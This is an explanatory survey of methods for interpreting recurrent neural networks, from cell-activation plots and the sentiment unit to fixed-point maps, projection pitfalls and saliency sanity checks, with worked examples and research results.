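Karpathy and colleagues made plots like this for networks that read a text one character at a time and predict the next character. They trained LSTMs, gated recurrent units and simple recurrent networks with one to three layers, on *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and on the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). The basic procedure for an LSTM cell is:

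1. Run the network over a text and record the cell state $c$ after each character.
2. Colour each character by $\tanh(c)$, for instance from red at −1 to blue at +1.
3. Look for what the strongly coloured stretches have in common, and write it down as a hypothesis.
4. Test the hypothesis on new texts for which rival hypotheses predict different colours.

Suppose a plot colors a cell's activation blue inside quotations and red elsewhere. The cell might track quotation marks, or it might respond to the style of dialogue. Someone could test this by putting quotation marks around plain narration and removing them from a conversation.

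Step 4 matters because a network has hundreds of cells to choose from. If a passage alternates between quotation and narration in eight stretches, a cell that is on or off at random in each stretch has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the pattern. Among 500 such cells, about two would look like perfect quotation detectors.

Besides a cell for quotations, Karpathy and colleagues found cells that turn on inside comments and strings in the code, and inside the parentheses after an "if". Another cell's activation increases as the code is more deeply indented. A line-length cell starts each line at a high value and decays with every character until the next line break. During training, the error signal reached back only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy estimated that he could interpret about 5% of the cells.

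The network's predictions suggest that it uses this kind of information. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a statistical model that uses only the last 20 characters. When a closing brace was up to 20 characters from its opening brace, the LSTM predicted it only slightly better than the statistical model did. The LSTM's advantage grew for distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. But this comparison doesn't show that the predictions depend on the particular cells in the plots. Testing that would require changing a cell's value and checking whether the predictions change.

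Gate values indicate how long cells can retain information. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was below 0.1 (nearly closed) or above 0.9 (nearly open). Several forget gates were almost always above 0.9, so their cells kept nearly all of their old content as they added new content. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell responded only to the current character. In the first layer, most gates spent little time at either extreme, which the researchers could not explain.

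A plot of the cell state shows what a cell stores, but the output gate can keep that information from being passed on. *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) trains a linear classifier for each kind of vector inside a two-layer LSTM to predict the next word from that vector alone. The top layer's hidden state gave a perplexity of 70, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 70 equally likely words, and the full network's perplexity was 66.5. The perplexity for the top layer's cell state was several orders of magnitude higher. A cell can therefore have a clear meaning even if its state doesn't directly reveal the next prediction.

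### Searching for similar passages

Colouring text by one cell at a time is slow, and many features may involve several cells. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that starts from a passage instead of a unit. It draws every unit's value as a line above the text. The user selects a span of words, such as "a little prince", and a threshold $\ell$. The tool finds the set $S_1$ of units that stay at or above $\ell$ throughout the span. The user can also require these units to be below $\ell$ just before or after the span.

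To see what these units have in common, the tool looks for other spans that activate them. Let $h_i(t)$ now be the value of unit $i$ just after the network has read word $t$ (in the earlier notation, $h_i(t+1)$). For a candidate span from word $a$ to word $b$, the tool computes

$$S_2 = \{\, i : h_i(t) \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b \,\}$$

and ranks the candidates by the number of units in both sets. If two candidates tie, the one with fewer additional active units comes first. The user sees the best 50 and can colour their words by grammatical category or another annotation.

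Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, though they began with different words. Selecting the start of a verb phrase returned verb phrases. To check this outside the tool, they computed $S_1$ for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated collection and projected the sets onto a plane, where the two kinds of phrase formed largely separate groups.

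This tells us about a set of units rather than any single one. Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units with a clear meaning for text and DNA, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They had more success with a network trained on 219,000 guitar chords from popular songs, where some units turned on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. The regular structure of the songs probably explains why.

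### Averaging a unit's response to each word

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, take the opposite route with a tool called RNNVis. They ask how much each word usually changes a unit. If the word $w$ occurs $N_w$ times, unit $i$'s expected response to it is

$$\hat s_i(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t:\, x(t) = w} \big( h_i(t) - h_i(t-1) \big)$$

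The bracket is the unit's value just after the word minus its value just before. For an LSTM, the cell state replaces $h$. The words with the largest positive or negative averages then describe the unit. This average describes the unit over a whole collection of texts, whereas relevance propagation divides one activation among the words of one text.

The average can hide important words, as an invented example shows. Suppose a unit is near +0.9 inside quotations and near −0.9 outside, and the text uses the same mark to open and close them:

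| Word or mark | Change at each occurrence | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | +1.8, −1.8, +1.8, −1.8 | 0 |
| "dear" | +0.1, +0.3, +0.2, +0.2 | +0.2 |
| "the" | +0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The quotation mark controls the unit but gets the same score as "the", while "dear" gets the highest score because it occurs mostly in dialogue. RNNVis also plots the spread of the changes, which would be very wide for the quotation mark, so a user could notice the problem from that plot.

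Ming and colleagues then treat units and words as two sets of points, with $\hat s_i(w)$ as the strength of the link between unit $i$ and word $w$. A co-clustering algorithm groups both sets at once, pairing each group of units with a group of words. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, one group of words contained prepositions such as "with" and "by", and another contained verbs such as "would" and "could".

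The tool also helped an expert find a fault in a 50-unit network that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Strongly negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the clusters. The training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, the words appeared, and accuracy on new reviews rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

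Four other experts explored both networks with the tool, and all of them correctly guessed which one was better. Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16. The experts also only had to pick the better network, which is easier than predicting what a particular unit will do.

### The sentiment unit

The most famous unit in a recurrent network tracks whether a review is favourable. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They trained a simple classifier on the units' final values to separate positive from negative reviews, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the others.

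On full-length film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Text coloured by the unit's value turns green or red as the opinion shifts within a review. However, Radford and colleagues drew their six examples from 100 reviews they had picked for high contrast, so typical reviews may look less clear.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, which produced mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively. This is much stronger evidence than a plot because it shows that the unit affects the output. However, the control over sentiment was imperfect. One of the "negative" samples begins "Great little item", and Radford and colleagues did not measure how often the intervention worked.

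Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much of the network's information about sentiment is in this unit. They trained classifiers with and without it, with these accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Stanford film-review sentences | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
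| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit hardly affects classification, so the other units must contain nearly the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets classified the Stanford sentences better than the sentiment unit did, although comparing 100 units with one is a little unfair. They removed the unit only from the classifier's input, so it still worked inside the network and may have influenced the other units. Their results show that the unit is not necessary for classification and refute the suggestion that almost all of the network's information about sentiment sits in one number. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that the unit tracks sentiment.

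The final values of the units also depend heavily on how a text ends. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford sentence, the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17% accuracy. A classifier that used each unit's average over the text was still right 89.13% of the time. For full-length reviews, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten brought accuracy down to about 50%. Anyone who plots only a unit's last value could easily miss this dependence.

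*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in a range of later language models, and that changing activations along that direction affects the output. A direction can combine many units, which is consistent with the redundancy that Donnelly and Roegiest found.

### Units that carry grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of disabling individual units before they plotted any. They studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They tested it on subject-verb agreement in phrases such as "the boy near the cars greets", where the verb has to agree with "boy" although "cars" is closer. They counted how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong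 one, then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to zero in turn.

Only two units brought accuracy down to around chance on the difficult sentences. Unit 988 mattered for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones:

| Sentences | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets the guy" | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| "The boy near the cars greets the guy" | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
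| "The boys near the car greet the guy" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| Sentences from real texts | 93.9% | 75.3% | Little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. The invented sentences were useful because a test on real texts alone would have missed unit 988 (last row).

Plots of the gates show how the units keep the subject's grammatical number. At the subject, the forget gate closes and clears the cell, and the input gate opens if the subject has the number that the unit stores. The forget gate then stays close to 1 until the verb, while the input gate closes so that the second noun's number does not enter the cell. Both units store their number as a negative value, so a search in LSTMVis with a positive threshold would not select them.

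These gates need a signal for when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units from which they could predict how deeply each word is nested in the sentence, and plotted the best candidates. The value of unit 1150 stays positive from the subject to its verb, even when another verb comes in between, and then drops sharply. Its exceptionally large weights to the number units push their forget gates open and their input gates shut, as storage requires.

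The plots, weights and ablations (setting units to zero) support each other here, which makes this one of the best-understood features in a recurrent network. The role of unit 1150 is less certain. Setting it alone to zero did not reduce accuracy to chance, so other units can probably perform part of its function. The network also has at least ten units that record whether the most recent noun is singular or plural. These units help with simple sentences, but when the network reads "cars", the plural replaces the singular they stored for "boy".

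### Synthesizing text that excites a unit

Activation maximization would avoid the need to find suitable sentences, but it doesn't carry over directly to text. It changes the input in small steps, which is possible for a pixel's brightness but not for a choice of word such as "good" or "great". The network turns each word $w$ into a vector $e_w$, but gradient ascent on that vector usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

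An invented example with one-number word vectors shows the difficulty. Let "film" be 0 and "good" be 1, and let a unit's activation be $a(e) = 1 - |2e - 1|$. Starting from "film", the ascent moves to 0.5, where the activation is 1, but no word has that vector, and the activation is 0 for both real words. The gradient at "film" is 2, which gives an estimate that replacing "film" with "good" will raise the activation by 2. The replacement actually leaves the activation at 0. The estimate is wrong because a gradient describes the effect of small changes to the vector, and replacing a word is a large change.

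One solution is to do without gradients, try many replacements and keep those that raise the activation. This is reliable but slow for long texts. Another is to give each word in the vocabulary an adjustable score $z_w$ and feed the network a weighted mixture of word vectors:

$$e = \sum_w p_w\, e_w, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{(z_w + g_w)/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{(z_v + g_v)/\tau}}$$

The scores can change gradually, so gradient ascent works on them. The $g_w$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution that lead the ascent to different words. The temperature $\tau$ controls how mixed the input is. Without the random numbers, two words with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27% at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the higher-scoring word gets more than 99.99%. A low temperature forces the ascent towards real words and, in the example, rules out the mixture of half "film" and half "good", which excites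 the unit but isn't a word.

Nina Poerner and colleagues used this technique in 2018 to synthesize short phrases for individual units. With any method, the last step is to take the best word at each position and measure the activation again, because the mixture may activate the unit much more strongly than the chosen words do. The phrase also need not be grammatical. Penalizing improbable text would make the phrase more readable, but the penalty would be a prior, with the same risks as for images. Another difficulty with recurrent networks is that the gradients of a hidden state are very sensitive to the previous state, as Ming and colleagues point out.

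Networks that read measurements instead of words don't have the problem of discrete inputs, so they can be tested with simple signals. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) took single cells out of trained LSTMs, fed them a sudden step or a sine wave, and recorded how strongly and how fast each cell responded. In networks for handwritten digits and carbon dioxide levels, removing the cells with the strongest responses hurt performance the most. In a network for protein structure, it made little difference which cell they removed. An isolated cell no longer receives signals from the other cells, so it may respond differently than it does in the full network.

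### Plans on a game board

Activation maps can be combined with plots over time to study a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a network with three LSTM layers that use convolutions instead of ordinary matrix multiplications and run three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state is a stack of 32 grids, called channels, with one cell for each square of the board. A channel's activation map therefore lines up with the board, and a series of maps shows how the channel's activations change as the network computes.

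Thomas Bush and colleagues had trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict future moves from the hidden state. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the probes revealed a plan that affected the network's moves and seemed to grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read much of the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 20 that are active on the squares from which a box will move in a particular direction, 10 that do the same for the player, and 29 that combine directions. They call these 59 the path channels. If a box will move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its path and a "right" channel on the next two.

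To test the labels, they erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 random path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

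They also edited activations to make the network choose a different move, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Box plan, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Player plan, through a probe | 20.7% |

The first row is the least informative about planning, because its channels come just before the output. The player channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues give this as the reason for those channels' low score. All these scores concern the next move, so they don't show that an edit changes the rest of the plan consistently.

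The weights help explain how the plan grows. Some filters between path channels copy an activation to the neighbouring square in the channel's direction, and others extend the path backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so that another route can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from this account that stronger filters would support longer paths. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when they multiplied the filters' weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle.

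This result comes from one puzzle, but few displays have led to a successful change in a network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels and similar filters in four other networks trained from different starting points. Even in this unusually readable network, they could not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

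## Mapping recurrent states as trajectories and fixed points

The hidden state of a recurrent network can be interpretable as a whole even when its individual units are not. Suppose a network keeps a count $s$, which goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and a switch $m$, which goes 1, −1, 1, −1. One unit holds $h_1 = s + 2m$, which goes 2, −1, 4, 1, and another holds $h_2 = 2s - m$, which goes −1, 3, 3, 7. Neither sequence looks like a count or a switch, but $(h_1 + 2h_2)/5$ recovers the count exactly. If a hundred units each held a different weighted sum of $s$ and $m$, their individual curves would be puzzling, but all the states would lie in a single plane of the hundred-dimensional space.

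We can plot the network's whole state as a single point instead of plotting individual units. As the network processes a sequence of inputs, the point moves along a trajectory. The most useful states to find are the fixed points, which the network maps to themselves while the input stays constant.

### Making the map

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the search for fixed points that most later work uses. The whole procedure goes like this:

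1. Run the network on many ordinary sequences and record the state after every step. For an LSTM, the state is $h$ and $c$ together.
2. Compute the principal components of the recorded states. These are perpendicular directions, the first of which has the largest possible variance, the second the largest of what remains, and so on. Plot each trajectory along the first two or three.
3. Hold the input $x$ constant, often at zero, and look for states that hardly move by minimizing

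$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,\|F(h,x) - h\|^2$$

4. Repeat the search from hundreds of recorded states, because each search finds only one point.
5. At each solution $h^*$, compute the Jacobian matrix $J$, whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which component $i$ of the next state changes with component $j$ of the current one. Its eigenvalues show whether nearby states approach $h^*$ or leave it.

Step 3 is necessary because running the network finds only the stable fixed points. The state moves away from the others.

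The smallest useful example has one unit and no input:

$$h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t))$$

The update $h \mapsto \tanh(2h)$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.9575. Its slope is $2(1 - \tanh^2(2h))$, which is 2 at the origin, so a small deviation from 0 roughly doubles at each step. A state that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94. At ±0.9575 the slope is about 0.17, so each step removes about 83% of a small deviation. The unit therefore settles at one of two values, so it can store one bit.

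An input can flip the bit. If the update is $\tanh(2h + x)$ and the unit is at 0.9575, a single pulse of −1 moves it to 0.72, and it then climbs back. A pulse of −3 moves it to −0.80, and it continues to −0.9575. The unstable fixed point at 0 separates the two memories. Running the network would almost never reveal this point, but minimizing $q$ by small steps leads there from any start between −0.44 and 0.44.

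### From eigenvalues to memory

With many units, the update near a fixed point is approximately linear. Write $\Delta$ for the distance from $h^*$ and $B$ for the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. If the search used zero input, then

$$\Delta(t+1) \approx J\,\Delta(t) + B\,x(t)$$

An input first changes the state by $Bx$, and $k$ steps later this change has become

$$J^k B x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,(\ell_a \cdot Bx)$$

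Each term in the sum is a mode. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the input enters the mode, the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the mode shows up in the state, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ sets how fast it fades. A mode shrinks to about 37% of its size in $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$ steps:

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in steps | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
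| 0.17 | 0.6 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 90% |

An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a memory of about 100 steps, and an eigenvalue of exactly 1 would keep a value forever. A line attractor is a row of fixed points, each with an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction of the row. It can store any value within a range, whereas the one-unit memory stores only a sign.

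### Memories, oscillations and averages

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on networks whose workings nobody had designed. One had 1,000 units and three inputs, each of which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its corresponding input, so there were eight possible combinations of signs to remember. The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

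From the map, Sussillo and Barak suspected that the saddles separate the memories, as 0 does in the one-unit example. They confirmed this by increasing the size of one pulse in small steps. The trajectories passed closer and closer to a saddle until, at a certain pulse size, the state went on to the other memory.

Another network had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. Its fixed points exist only while that input is on, so the search for them has to include the input. Every oscillation circled a fixed point with two unstable directions, and the imaginary parts of the two eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency. The match is striking because the trajectories run far from the fixed points, where there was no obvious reason to expect the linear approximation to work.

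A third network had to output the average of the last two pulses. Because the pulses could have any size, the network needed to store two continuous values. It had only two true fixed points. The search also found a sheet of slow points, where the state drifts visibly over 1,000 seconds but hardly at all during a normal run of about 30 seconds. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with the linear approximation at the nearest slow point. This worked well for storing a new pulse, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but was much less accurate for moving the previous pulse into the older slot, where the error was 0.074. They describe their tasks as intentionally simple.

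### Counting good and bad words

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. They learned very little from the curves of single units. But when they computed the principal components of an LSTM's states over 1,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the first two or three accounted for about 90% of the variance. In an untrained network, the states spread over many more dimensions.

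In the plane of the first two components, all trajectories start near the middle. Words such as "amazing" move the state one way, words such as "horrible" move it the other way, and neutral words barely move it. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that runs in the direction of the output layer's weights. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average review has about 175 words, and over that length the slowest mode keeps 84% of a word's effect and the next two keep 17% each.

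Maheswaranathan and colleagues then checked each part of this account separately. Without input, the network's state soon nearly stopped moving. At fixed points all along the line, the slowest mode pointed in the line's direction, and positive and negative words had opposite effects on it. The researchers concluded that in nearly all cases the network simply counts positive and negative words. That would also explain why Donnelly and Roegiest could remove a sentiment unit from a classifier's input with so little effect, since a running total can be spread over many units.

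The linear approximation predicted a single step with an error of around 10% of the length of the state. This measure is lenient because most words hardly move the state, so predicting no movement would often give a small error too. Over many steps the errors added up, the trajectories diverged, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the poor performance came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself.

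Word counting also misses the effects of word order. A classifier that ignores order was right on 93.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, though it beat all four networks on film reviews from IMDB. The gap on Yelp may come from phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies such effects with an invented task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" negates the next four. The trained network again had a line of slow points, but it also had separate, short-lived modes for the two modifiers, which a plot along the slowest direction alone would not show.

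### The same map from different weights

Although the sentiment networks differed in architecture and training data, nearly all of them had the same line (a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation). To test this kind of agreement on a much larger scale, the same group trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, including the three-bit memory (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*). They varied the architecture, nonlinearity, number of units, weight penalty and random seed.

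A common way to compare two networks is to measure how well a linear transformation aligns their responses to the same inputs. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this, the networks grouped by architecture, and a trained network could resemble an untrained one of the same architecture more than a trained one of a different architecture. So they reduced each memory network to a graph, in which the nodes are fixed points and each arrow gives the probability that a state starting just beside one point ends up at another. These graphs were very similar across architectures. However, the researchers discarded every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. The discarded networks were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have had a different graph.

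When separately trained networks arrive at similar fixed points, the similarity may be due to training as much as to the task. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) first trained 40 ordinary networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All 40 used lines of approximate fixed points. They then trained another network on the same task, with an extra penalty whenever its activity could linearly predict that of an ordinary one. This network also solved the task, but it kept the running sum in oscillating patterns. It still had fixed points, but all were unstable and apparently not involved in storage, so mapping them with the usual search would not explain how the network remembers.

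Milder changes can also alter the solution. In a mathematical model of recall, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) finds that a preference for small weights leads to storage along one direction, while a preference for low activity leads to short bursts of amplification spread over many modes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that separate training runs on the same task produced structurally different solutions. A map from one network is a good first guess about another, but it needs to be checked against the second network.

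### States without fixed points of their own

A recurrent network can have several distinct modes of behaviour without having a stable fixed point for each, as Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They trained recurrent networks that receive only random noise as input to produce outputs with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model, which is a random process that jumps among a few unobserved states, each with its own output probabilities.

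Every trajectory went to a single fixed point when the noise was off, but with noise the state circled in closed orbits that grew with the strength of the noise. It lingered in slow regions, each with its own typical output, and crossed quickly between them. Standard linearization at the fixed point explained little of this, so Torre and colleagues restarted the network many times from chosen places on the orbit with different noise. The trajectories spread out from the slow regions but stayed together once a crossing had begun, so the noise determined when the network switched but had little effect on how it crossed.

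Torre and colleagues also traced the switching to specific units, which most maps of this kind don't attempt. In a network that imitated a two-state model, two groups of three units became active just as the state began to cross between regions. Silencing a group trapped the state in its current region, and doubling the group's activity made the state overshoot the next region. Changing the noise that reached other units did not stop the switching. These interventions support their account considerably better than a plot of orbits would.

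Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, mapped the states of recurrent networks that classify requests such as "play music" or "get weather". With seven equally common intents, the trajectories start together and fan out word by word into seven clusters. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ for a point with average distance $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and the final states averaged between 0.72 and 0.81 in the full space. Yet the networks had only three to five stable fixed points, too few for each intent to have its own, so the state at the end of a sentence is evidently not always where the network would settle if it kept running.

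They repeated the analysis on airline requests, 74% of which concern flights. For each intent they compared the separation of its final states with the alignment between the centre of those states and the direction that the output layer reads. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms:

| Intent | Test sentences | Silhouette | Alignment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
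| Flight | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Aircraft | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Flight number | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Meal | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

In the middle rows, a viewer who judged the network's accuracy by its clusters would be wrong. The network classifies most requests about aircraft correctly even though they don't form a cluster of their own, and it misclassifies most requests for flight numbers even though they do. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues attribute the flight-number errors to poor alignment, which is plausible, but they didn't change the output weights to see whether the errors went away. With eight or nine sentences per intent, the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

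### How the map misleads

A projection can hide a dimension that the output depends on. Suppose one component of the state varies with a standard deviation of 10 and another is always +1 or −1. The second has about 1% of the variance, so a plot of the first principal component leaves it out, even if the output depends on nothing else. In Sussillo and Barak's memory network, the input pulses lie outside the first three principal components, so the researchers had to add an input direction to the plot to show what pushes the state from one memory to another. Two trajectories that cross in the plot may also be far apart in the full space.

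Projection can also make clusters look better separated than they are. For example, two groups of states might have centres 4 apart along one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 along that axis and along each of 100 others. On the first principal component, two members of the same group are about 1.1 apart on average, and members of different groups are about 4 apart. In the full space these distances are 14.2 and 14.8, which are nearly equal. The plot shows a real gap along one axis but omits the variation along the other 100. In the seven-intent study the effect was harmless, since projection raised the silhouette scores by only 0.01 to 0.04.

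A search for fixed points can report one that doesn't exist. The update $h(t+1) = h(t) + h(t)^2 + 0.0001$ has no fixed point, but at $h = 0$ the state moves by only 0.0001 per step, so $q$ is $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which is below the cutoff of $10^{-8}$ in the intent study. The slope there is exactly 1, as it would be for a perfect memory, but a state that starts at −0.5 drifts past 0 and reaches 0.5 in roughly 300 steps. Treating $h = 0$ as a fixed point wouldn't matter for a sentence of 20 words, but it would for a sequence of 1,000 steps.

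Researchers often use "fixed point" for both true fixed points and points where the state moves slowly. Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) say in *JEDI* that theirs are slow points. They fitted a model to the recorded activity of a network whose slow points were already known and recovered nearly the same arrangement, so slow points can be good landmarks. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), every trained network that stored an angle did so on a surface where the state moves slowly. It makes sense to report the speed and compare it with the length of the task.

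Changing inputs are a more serious difficulty, because the fixed points move with them. Zero input was a fair choice for the sentiment networks, whose average word vector is almost zero, but a poor one for the networks that run on noise. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) studied an extreme case, the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that processes an image over 50 internal steps. Its memory changes at every step, so he froze the memory at each step in turn and searched for the fixed point of the resulting map. The state was on average 41.4 away from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one, which means it follows the moving fixed point one step behind. A single plot with stationary fixed points could not show this lag.

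In the same network, all the eigenvalues at the fixed points were below 1, with a median of 0.15 for the largest, yet small changes in some directions typically grew about threefold in one step. This happens when the modes are far from perpendicular. The matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no eigenvalue other than 0.15. But it turns a change of (0, 1) into one of length 3.0, then 0.9, then 0.2. A table of time constants would miss the initial burst, which could be the part that the network uses.

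Neighbour-embedding methods such as t-SNE and UMAP need the most caution. They don't project the states. They arrange points on the page so that states which are close neighbours stay neighbours. In t-SNE, the weight of $h_j$ as a neighbour of $h_i$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}$$

where the method sets each $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another with the same number of points, its $\sigma_i$ are ten times as large and the weights come out the same, so the two clusters look about equally wide. Two clusters $10\sigma$ apart have weights of about $10^{-22}$, which is as good as zero. At $100\sigma$ the weights are even smaller, but the picture has no way to show the difference. Readers can use such a plot to find groups of similar states and then measure the actual distances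 between them.

"Continuous Thought Machines" reported waves of activity travelling across a UMAP plot of the network's neurons. Hannagan confirmed the waves without UMAP by sorting the neurons according to when their component of the moving fixed point peaks. He also found that the two strongest patterns over time account for only 38% of the variance in the fixed point's movement, so a two-dimensional plot of this network would leave out most of that variance.

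### Who can read it

A reader who knows what an eigenvalue is can use a good map to predict how the network will respond to new inputs. From the sentiment map, they can work out that "delicious" counts nearly as much in the first sentence of a review as in the last, and that shuffling the words should seldom change the predicted sentiment. They would also know where the map is unreliable, for instance with "not bad". If understanding means being able to predict what an input will do, this reader understands one feature, the balance of opinion so far, but not any particular unit.

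A person without that background sees two coloured clouds and a line. They could probably tell that positive words push the state one way and negative words the other, which is correct and useful. But the plot alone doesn't show how long a word's effect lasts, because that information is in the eigenvalues. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their equations with the network but did not ask readers to predict anything, so we can only guess how much people learn from the picture itself.

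## Checking that a display reflects how the network works

A picture alone doesn't show how much of it depends on what the network has learned. The easiest way to find out is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and make the display again. Researchers can also compare the activations that a synthetic image causes in every layer with those that photographs cause. In the most laborious checks, they change the input or the network in controlled ways and measure the effect, which can take months for a handful of units.

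### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heatmap can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same after the learning is erased. Their main test works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for one class score of a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and make the heatmap again.
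3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

They applied the test to Inception v3, an image classifier that they randomized in 17 blocks, and to small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. One way they measured similarity was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with and without the signs of the values.

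| Display | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes, even when all weights are random |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the two displays above) | Hardly changes, even when all weights are random |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs become unrelated |

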